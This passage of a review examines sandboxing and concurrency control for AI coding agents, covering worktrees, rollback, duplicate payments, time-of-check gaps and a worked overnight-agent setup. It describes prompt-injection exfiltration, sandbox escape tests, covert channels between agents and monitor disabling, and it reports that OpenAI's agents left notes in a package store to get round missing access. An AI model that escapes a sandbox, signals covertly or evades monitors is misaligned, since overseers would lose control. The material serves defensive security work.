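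Yang and colleagues limit the claim to agents that share state that can change and take a long time to reason. Concurrency is less of a problem for agents with separate inputs, whose main problems may be reasoning, planning or communication. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they discuss the trade-offs between methods only qualitatively.

Yang and colleagues take their figures from other people's studies of multi-agent systems. In one study, 36.9% of failures came from misalignment between agents, which they attribute to stale reads and inconsistent information. In another, 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting their work too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. But agents can also be misaligned because one misunderstood the task, and they can fail to agree even when all have up-to-date information. So the percentages are better read as upper limits on the share of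 failures that concurrency control could prevent.

Khan's *Verified Detection* paper, by contrast, says that concurrency failures are largely missing from existing lists of multi-agent failures, which mostly record other problems, such as agents that repeat steps or act against their own reasoning. It argues that they are missing because current tests rarely make agents compete for the same data. This gap weakens the figures Yang and colleagues use, but it also means that nobody yet knows how common concurrency failures are.

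A fair test of whether concurrency caused a failure is to run the same agents one at a time on the same tasks. If the failure disappears, concurrency was probably the cause. Mraz and colleagues did something close to this with four coding tasks, averaging five runs of each. On the easiest task, agents recovered from their mistakes even without coordination and finished up to 2.4 times faster. On two others, every plan was defective, even when the agents ran one at a time.

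The fourth task was to remove an outdated option from Django, a framework for building websites. The agents succeeded when they took turns. When they worked in parallel and the system controlled only which task had to finish before another could start, they took about 40% less time but broke the code. For example, the plan allowed two agents to write to the same test file.

Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies between what the agents read and wrote. The new plan worked and was still 1.23 times faster than having the agents take turns, so it kept about half of the time saved. However, the comparison doesn't include the failed run needed to produce that plan.

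## Where do sandboxing and concurrency control overlap?

Developers often use the same techniques to confine agents and to stop them from interfering with each other's work. For example, giving each agent its own copy of the files makes agents less likely to overwrite each other's changes, and may also keep them from accessing the originals. Research doesn't always separate the two purposes either. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorts 39 papers by the mechanism they study. The category for systems that confine what an agent's actions can affect includes two that mainly undo an agent's changes. Undoing changes is useful, but it can't make a password secret again after the agent has sent it out.

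### Separate working copies

Git, a version-control system, keeps a project's history in a repository, which normally has one working folder. A worktree is an additional folder with its own copy of the files and its own branch, or line of changes. Two agents in separate worktrees can both edit `utils.py` without affecting each other's version. Somebody later merges the branches to combine their changes.

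Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much this helps. In their system, CAID, a manager agent works out the dependencies between parts of a project and assigns a part to an "engineer" agent once its dependencies are finished. Each engineer edits and tests the code in its own worktree, and the manager then tries to merge the result into the main branch. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer that submitted the change fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

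For comparison, Geng and Neubig put all the engineers in one shared folder, where the manager simply told them to work on different files. They used two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a research paper's main contributions, and a language model marks it. In Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries that have to pass existing tests. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

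| Setup | PaperBench score | Average steps on PaperBench | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 66.8 | 53.1% |
| Several agents in a shared folder | 55.5% | 190.0 | 56.1% |
| Several agents in worktrees (CAID) | 63.3% | 168.3 | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, several agents in a shared folder did slightly worse than one agent alone. Worktrees raised the score by 7.8 points, and extra computation can't explain the gain because the agents in the shared folder took more steps. On Commit0-Lite, where the files make the dependencies clearer, instructions alone produced half the improvement.

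Some of these differences could be luck. Two CAID runs on the same library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of its tests, largely because the manager assigned a crucial file in one run and not in the other. Although CAID produced better work than a single agent, it took longer on both benchmarks and cost about twice as much on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite.

A worktree does almost nothing for security, because it is only a folder. An agent in one has the user's normal permissions, so it can open a neighbouring worktree or `~/.aws/credentials` as easily as its own files. In places, CAID relies on instructions that a compromised agent could ignore, such as telling engineers not to commit changes to certain shared files.

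Giving each agent its own container and copy of the repository helps more with both problems than giving each a worktree on the same machine. The container keeps the host's other files out of the agent's reach. It also lets two agents each start a test server on port 8080, which would cause a conflict if they were working in worktrees.

Neither arrangement ensures that the finished pieces work together. Lyu and colleagues point out that a line-by-line merge detects only textual conflicts, so the merged program may not compile. A stale read can therefore still break the program, as when one agent renames a function that another is using. Each branch passes its own tests, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict because the agents changed different files. Tests catch the error only if they are run on the merged version and use the renamed function. Lyu and colleagues doubt that a reviewing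 model would be reliable either, since it would have to infer each agent's intent from the merged code.

Software can merge some data automatically, such as a counter that agents only add to, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. But merging this way can break a limit on the total. If two agents each have a copy of an account with $100 in it and each spends $80, merging their subtractions leaves the account $60 overdrawn.

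Other tasks don't allow private copies at all. An agent repairing a live cluster must eventually change the cluster itself, as must every other agent working on it.

### Undoing a failed action

Databases group changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies this idea to an agent's tool calls. His sandbox handles a command in four steps:

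1. It classifies the command. Read-only commands run immediately, and commands on a list of destructive ones don't run at all.
2. For any other command, it copies the workspace.
3. It runs the command.
4. If the command fails, it restores the copy. If the command succeeds, it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

If Sₜ is the state before command C, and Δ_C is the change that C makes, the next state is

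Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Δ_C if C succeeds, and Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ if C fails.

If an installation crashes halfway, the sandbox discards its changes, so the project isn't left half changed. However, the sandbox determines whether a command succeeded from its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. A command that deletes all the source code returns the code for success, so the sandbox keeps the deletion unless that command is on the list. The sandbox can also discard an edit that the agent may have wanted to keep, because a command that edits a file and then runs the tests returns an error if a test fails.

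Yan reports that the sandbox blocked every high-risk command and rolled back every failure, but the evidence is thin. He used ten scenarios, with 20 attempts in each of four categories. Even if the 20 attempts in a category were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The model also had only 26 million parameters, so it was much less inventive than the models people use as coding agents.

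The blocking result is weaker still, because the blocked commands were already on the sandbox's list. Real lists tend to have gaps. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of evasion.

The sandbox also seems to slow commands down more than Yan says. He gives the overhead as 14.5%, but in his measurements an installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, which is 39% longer. Copying a 250-megabyte workspace took most of the extra time, so a larger project would take longer.

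Restoring a whole folder can also create a concurrency problem. If another agent saves a file there while the command is running, the rollback erases that file too. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar complaint from users of the coding editor Cursor that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. To prevent this, a transactional sandbox has to give each agent a private copy of the folder or lock the folder until the command finishes.

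*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes rollback much faster by saving only what has changed. It stores files in layers. A checkpoint freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top for later changes, and a rollback switches back to the earlier layers. DeltaBox also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, because restoring only the files would leave outdated file contents in the program's memory.

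In coding tests, a DeltaBox checkpoint took an average of 10.83 milliseconds, and a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds. DeltaBox hid the checkpoint delay by doing the work while the agent waited for the model. E2B, which takes snapshots of whole virtual machines, needed about 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback. At DeltaBox's speed, an agent can try several fixes, returning to the same starting point after each one.

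DeltaBox is fast partly because it separates these attempts less strictly. It runs many attempts in one microVM, each with its own process and its own layer of project files, but they share a kernel, a network proxy and all files outside the project. The microVM still protects the host, but an attempt that took control of the kernel could interfere with all the others. That risk seems acceptable when one user's agent is trying different solutions to one task, but two customers' agents should have separate virtual machines.

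### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores only the state that the sandbox saved. Once a mail server has accepted a message, restoring the agent's files removes the agent's record of the message, but the recipient still has it. A rollback can't retrieve leaked data either. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat a package download after a rollback, but that undoing a change to a remote database requires cooperation from outside the sandbox.

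One solution is to hold outgoing actions until the task has succeeded. For example, an agent could put its emails in an outbox, and the harness would send them only at the end. This doesn't work if the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

Another way to undo a change is a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. CoAgent uses this method, so each of its tools must specify how to reverse a change before making it. But a refund is a second payment, which may arrive days later and may not cover the fees. No action reliably compensates for leaked data, since some of it, such as a medical history, can't be replaced the way a stolen password can.

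A rollback can even make an agent repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays a bill, crashes, and resumes from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. It has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Payment services often catch duplicates by their reference number. An ordinary program would resend the same number, but Zheng and colleagues found that an agent generates a new one after the rollback, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

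In one study's experiment with a simulated bank, all ten runs that resumed from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. The checkpoint was deliberately placed just before the payment, so the experiment shows how the error happens but not how often. The study also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call with outside effects would happen exactly once.

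One-time approvals have the same weakness. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that recovery can revive permissions an agent has already used. A service can prevent this by recording which approvals have been used. One of the simulated services in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did this and rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

The record of a payment has to be stored where a rollback doesn't affect it. Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible action. If the agent tries to repeat a payment after a rollback, the program returns the original receipt. Another model would judge whether the new request means the same thing as the original, and it could make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested an implementation.

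Restoring only part of an agent's state causes a different problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Safe to Resume?* that some agents save only the conversation and task progress, others save the project files, and a few save the whole machine. The coding agent Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately. Suppose an agent removes a security flaw from a project, scans the project and notes that the scan passed. The user then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the history. The agent might publish the flawed files because its history still records a scan that passed.

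### When a check goes out of date

Computer scientists call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The agent checks something, the thing changes, and the agent then acts on the old result. Either a rollback or another agent can make that change.

Suppose a company allows agents to publish a report only if it contains no customer names. At 10:00, agent A scans the report and finds none. At 10:01, agent B adds some customer names for an internal meeting. At 10:02, agent A publishes the report. Both agents had permission for everything they did, but the published report contains customer names.

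This couldn't have happened if the agents had worked one at a time. If A had gone first, it would have published the report before the names were in it. If B had gone first, A's scan would have found the names and A couldn't have published the report. Serializability would therefore have prevented the leak, and concurrency control would have protected privacy as well as keeping the report consistent.

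This works only if the software that stores the report enforces the order, since a compromised agent might not wait its turn.

The software could instead scan a fixed copy of the report and publish that copy, as Sandlock does with network addresses, so later changes to the original don't affect what is published. Scanning the report again just before publishing is simpler, but unless the scan and the publication happen as a single step, the report could still change in the short gap between them.

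*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tested three defences against flaws that arise when something changes between an agent's check and the action that relies on it: rewriting prompts, watching for changes to things agents had already checked, and combining some checks and actions into single tools. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, the three together reduced the rate of these flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. Combining steps should work well where a developer knows in advance which check belongs to which action, but agents often decide that as they go.

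Rashidi sees the same error in many parts of agent security: authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". For example, an agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that needed it. A harness may also check an MCP tool's description at installation and trust it on every later call, even if the tool has changed. He notes that researchers who study changing files and those who study MCP tools don't cite each other, although rechecking immediately before use might help with both problems. The suggestion is sensible, but his review doesn't test it.

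He also includes Claude Code's startup flaw, which fits less well because nothing changed after the check.

### Shared resources as channels

Two agents in separate containers might share a cache of compiled code to avoid compiling the same code twice. If both write the same entry at once, they might corrupt it. A lock prevents this by making one agent wait for the other.

The cache also lets the agents leave each other messages. Yang and colleagues group writing a file with broadcasting a message, because both change an environment that other agents can observe. They focus on the conflicts these changes cause, but the grouping also explains why a shared cache or database weakens the separation between sandboxes. An agent that has read a malicious web page could pass the page's instructions to an agent that never opened it, and an agent with private data could pass the data to one with internet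 access.

Locking doesn't prevent this. If anything, it makes the channel more reliable, because each message arrives complete. Serializability doesn't prevent it either, because one agent writing a message and another reading it afterwards is a valid serial order. The messages that OpenAI's agents left in the package store would have been just as dangerous with perfect concurrency control.

Some concurrency control even adds channels. Locks are one example, as Lampson noticed, and CoAgent's notifications are another.

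As with the package store, private or strictly read-only caches would close the channel. They would also prevent the conflicts, but only because the agents would no longer share anything they could change.

Many agents have to share a resource, however. Suppose two clinics use agents to book patients into the same operating theatre. Both agents must be able to change the calendar, and a database transaction can stop them from booking the same slot. But if each booking includes a patient's name and a free-text note, each agent can read about the other clinic's patients, and a malicious instruction in one clinic's note can spread to the other clinic.

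The calendar could show each agent only whether a slot is free, and reveal names and notes only to the clinic that made the booking. The transaction would still prevent double bookings, and the agents could exchange much less information. They could still signal to each other one bit at a time by booking and cancelling slots. The hospital could slow this signalling by limiting how often each agent changes its bookings, but it can't prevent it entirely, because each agent has to know which slots the other has taken.

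## How strong a sandbox does a task need, and what does it cost?

A sandbox should be strong enough to keep the worst plausible outcome tolerable. Stronger sandboxes usually take longer to start, use more memory, block more legitimate work and make the agent harder to monitor. These drawbacks are worth accepting for an agent that works overnight where it could reach customer records, but mostly not for one that renames copies of holiday photos.

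### Delay and computing

Claude Code's process sandbox adds little delay, according to Anthropic, while claude.ai has to start a container and Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine. The wait matters more for short tasks. A microVM can be ready in under five seconds, including copying a repository and installing build tools. A five-second wait adds 0.4% to a 20-minute job but doubles the length of a five-second one.

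Isolation can also slow the work. IsolateGPT, a research system, separates an assistant's third-party apps and lets them interact only through controlled interfaces. Rashidi reports that its overhead was under 30% on most of the queries its developers tested. That figure isn't directly comparable with Airlock's 7%, because the two systems ran different tasks and defend against different attacks. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so nobody can reliably rank them by overhead.

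Keeping a sandbox running can cost more than starting it. A coding agent's sandbox has to preserve files and running programs between commands, so it takes up memory even while the agent waits for the model. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost of running agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. They expect this share to grow because the price of a given level of model ability has fallen steeply while the price of renting processors has barely changed.

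These percentages overstate the overhead of isolation, since an agent needs a processor to run its tests with or without a sandbox. The avoidable waste comes from reserving each sandbox's full allowance for the whole task. When Li and colleagues did this on a set of scientific tasks, the machine used only 23% of its processing capacity on average and never more than a fifth of its memory.

An operator can reduce the waste by putting more sandboxes on a machine than it could serve if they were all busy, but several may become busy at once and slow each other down. This is particularly harmful when an agent is trying to make a program faster, because the agent may blame its own change for a slowdown caused by crowding. Li and colleagues scored the same finished programs on a crowded machine and on one with reserved capacity. Crowding changed the scores by an average of 77%, and the individual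 changes varied widely.

The TideSand system holds back the model's reply until the machine has room to run the command in that reply. To the agent, this looks like a slow model. TideSand also moves idle sandboxes' memory to disk and occasionally stops a command and reruns it later. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation, and scores changed by only 4% on average.

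However, the savings come with security risks. TideSand's proxy records every request to the model and every reply, so private data accumulates there too. Li and colleagues also tested it with containers, which share a kernel. A company running agents for rival customers might reasonably pay for separate machines.

### Lost access and lost visibility

A sandbox that blocks too much makes tasks fail, and users may then switch it off. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. Withholding access that agents need can also create a security problem. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes in the package server because they lacked files they needed.

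It is therefore worth running a sample of real tasks with the limits on before deploying an agent. If many fail because the same file or package is missing, the operator can provide it. That is much safer than opening the whole network because one download failed.

Isolation also limits what a company's own security staff can see. For example, their monitoring software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Retrieving logs afterwards may not be enough for a company whose compliance rules depend on seeing what happens on each computer.

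A monitor inside the virtual machine would help with ordinary mistakes, but an agent that took control of the machine could disable the monitor. A proxy outside the machine can record connections live in a log that the agent can't alter, though it won't show which files the agent deleted.

### Choosing the limits

Sandbox strength isn't a single setting, because different risks call for different limits.

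An agent that handles sensitive data needs limits on what it can read and where it can send data, especially if it also reads untrusted content.

A more capable agent needs a stronger boundary separating it from the host. Rashidi cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness. He also reports that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that required users to turn off permissions. A separate boundary around the agent's built-in sandbox therefore makes sense for unattended work with sensitive data.

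If the agent can take actions that a snapshot can't reverse, such as payments, the operator should restrict its credentials or require approval.

Finally, how strong a sandbox needs to be depends on whether the user can judge what the agent is doing. An office worker often can't, and neither can an expert who leaves an agent running while she sleeps, so both need limits that don't depend on their approval.

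### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's security testers recommend nine controls for coding agents and call three of them mandatory. Their main concern is prompt injection.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Prevents the agent from planting code that runs later outside the sandbox |
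| Block changes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Some settings start programs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the host and find secrets |
| Put the whole code editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | Limits damage from add-ons and startup scripts |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Protects the host's kernel from attack |
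| Ask again each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Stops one approval from covering later, different actions |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | Prevents the agent from disclosing them |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from accumulating |

The second control covers files such as `~/.zshrc`, which some computers run whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that can edit this file can make the next terminal window run an attacker's program. The third control is the strictest, because NVIDIA doesn't want the agent to change its own configuration even with the user's approval. The user has to make the change by hand. A malicious setting saved in a shared repository could affect everyone who downloads the repository.

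NVIDIA combines these controls in four tiers. First, company-wide blocks apply, and nobody can override them. Second, the agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files. Third, specific exceptions cover other things the agent needs. Fourth, everything else requires approval. One of NVIDIA's example exceptions lets the agent read a particular login key, but a credential proxy would be safer where one is available.

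The mandatory list suits a coding agent on a developer's computer, but it isn't a minimum for every agent. For an email assistant, the main danger is what it can do through the mail service it has to contact, so a credential with limited permissions matters more than a rule about configuration files.

### Scoring a sandbox

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scoring system for comparing products, divides a sandbox into seven layers. It scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4:

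- 0 means no protection.
- 1 means the agent has to cooperate, so it can ignore the limit.
- 2 means software enforces the limit.
- 3 means the kernel enforces it and the agent can't undo it.
- 4 means the thing that needs protection isn't there to attack, as when a sandbox has no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how precisely the operator can set the limit. The announcement gives these strength scores for E2B, a cloud sandbox service, and for Claude Code with and without nono, another sandboxing tool:

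| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | Claude Code with nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Computing limits | 4 | None | None |
| File access | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network access | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Control of destructive actions | None | 2 | 3 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 3 |

E2B isolates the agent from the host very well but lets it read secrets in environment variables, a weakness that a single overall grade would hide. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, explains that the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. By that rule, E2B and Claude Code both fail on credentials, while Claude Code with nono passes.

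A sandbox can pass under the taxonomy and still leak data. Cowork's original design would probably have passed, because it had a virtual machine, a network proxy and credentials outside the sandbox, yet the attacker still got the files through an approved address. The leak depended on what one permitted service could do, which the taxonomy doesn't measure because it scores only the kind of control.

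The rule for combining products can also overstate protection. It takes the higher score for each layer, which is right only if the agent can't bypass the stronger product. If nono hides a key but another tool prints it, the combination shouldn't get a 3 for credentials.

TechRadar notes that the scores also don't cover what happens after a sandbox fails, such as whether anyone can stop the agent and replace stolen credentials, and that the logging score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. Most of the product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests, though the project provides a program for testing a real sandbox. The scores are useful for finding an obvious gap before buying a product, but they can't show that a particular installation is safe.

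### An unattended agent and a file of customer records

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its billing program overnight. The repository includes a test file with 10,000 real customer records. Customers write the bug reports, so an attacker could submit one. The numbers in this example are only reasonable starting points.

**Files.** The company should first have a script outside the sandbox copy the current code and replace the customer file with invented records in the same format. The script leaves out the version history, because Git keeps old versions of deleted files. The agent gets this copy in a new microVM that contains nothing else from the host.

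Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* shows why a boundary around the project folder isn't enough. It describes a setup for agents that read incoming security reports, where one danger is a malicious report containing a request for the user's cloud keys. Apache Magpie acknowledges that the setup reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk to the project's own files. In the billing example, those files include the customer records.

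Some bugs may appear only with real records. For these, the company can run the agent's code in a second microVM that holds the records and has no network connection. A program on the host copies the code across and returns only "pass" or "fail" to the agent, always after the same delay so that the timing reveals nothing. With a limit of 20 runs a night, at most 20 bits of customer data could leak each night, which is less than the about 33 bits in a random ten-digit phone number.

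The agent's microVM can connect only to a proxy for the model provider, a read-only server of approved packages, and a log server that the agent can't read from. The agent can't look up outside domain names. If it needs a missing package, it is instructed to report the problem and move on to the next bug.

**Credentials.** The proxy holds the model key and rejects requests that contain any other key, which would block the method used against Cowork. The agent doesn't need a login for the repository because it saves each fix as a patch (a file that lists the lines to change), and a program outside the microVM collects the patches. This program rejects any patch that changes agent settings or build scripts.

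**Resources.** The microVM gets four processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of disk. The job ends after six hours or $50 of model use, whichever comes first. The proxy enforces the spending limit.

**Logging.** The proxy records the time, destination and size of each request. The microVM also sends a list of commands to the log server, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. An agent that took control of the microVM could send false entries, so investigators should trust the proxy's record more. The company may have to build some of this itself. Hu studied 70 agent projects in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) and found that high-assurance auditing was rare, although moderate isolation was common.

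Nobody is watching at night, so a program on the host has to stop the agent automatically. If the agent tries to use a key that isn't its own or makes five blocked connection attempts, the program cuts the network, cancels the agent's access to the proxy and freezes the microVM so staff can examine it. Some alarms will be false because harmless packages sometimes try to send usage statistics, but occasionally losing a night's work is tolerable.

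**Disposal.** After a normal run, the company keeps the patches and logs and destroys both microVMs. After an emergency stop, it keeps the frozen machine until staff finish investigating. It deletes routine logs after 30 days.

Before the first night, an engineer should try to break each rule from inside the microVM and check that the stop program works. In the morning, a developer reviews the agent's patches and tests them in another sandbox, though none of these steps ensures that the bug fixes are good.

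### Changing the assumptions

The configuration changes if the repository contains nothing sensitive, or if four agents work on it at once:

| | One agent, customer records | One agent, no sensitive data | Four agents, customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Copy with invented records and no history | Full copy with history | A separate copy for each agent |
| Network | Model, approved packages and log server | Public websites as well | Model, approved packages and log server, with no shared cache that agents can change |
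| Tests on real records | 20 a night | None needed | 20 a night, shared among the four |
| Spending | $50 | $50 | $50 in total |
| Combining the work | Developer reviews the patches | Developer reviews the patches | A program merges one patch at a time and repeats the tests, then a developer reviews the result |
| Emergency stop | Stops the agent | Stops the agent | Stops all four |

An agent with no access to sensitive data can read public websites because it has nothing private to leak. It still shouldn't have unrestricted internet access, since it could attack someone else's systems. The model's API key also stays outside the sandbox, because a thief could use it to spend the company's money. If the agent runs on a rented machine with nothing else on it, a container may be enough.

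With four agents, the company has to set some limits for the group as a whole. If each agent had its own 20 tests on real records, together they could extract 80 bits, enough for two phone numbers. The agents also need concurrency control, so the merging program should send a patch back if another agent has changed a file that the patch's author relied on.

### Official guidance

The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the original version of this job. Replacing the customer records brings the job much closer to that advice, although a strict reader could object that the agent's code still runs on real records in the second microVM.

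The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. If an organisation uses an agent, the agencies recommend giving it little access at first and expanding that access only as evaluations justify. The agent should stop and ask a person in uncertain situations. High-risk agents should run in separate areas without write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete log entries.

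The agencies' recommendations include outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need human approval, which is hard to reconcile with unattended work. If a person had to approve every connection, the overnight agent couldn't contact its model. A sensible compromise is for a person to approve a short list of destinations beforehand and for the sandbox to block all others.

The guidance also asks for each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and for systems to check its permissions at every request. This would help the company with four agents work out which one made a suspicious connection, but not whether that agent was following a malicious bug report.

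NIST is also working on agent identity, but its work is at an earlier stage. In February it released a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that NIST is using the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents. The draft also proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems.

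The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a talk by one of its authors (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more on a rolling basis. The draft is a useful guide to the questions NIST is considering, but a company can't treat it as a finished standard.
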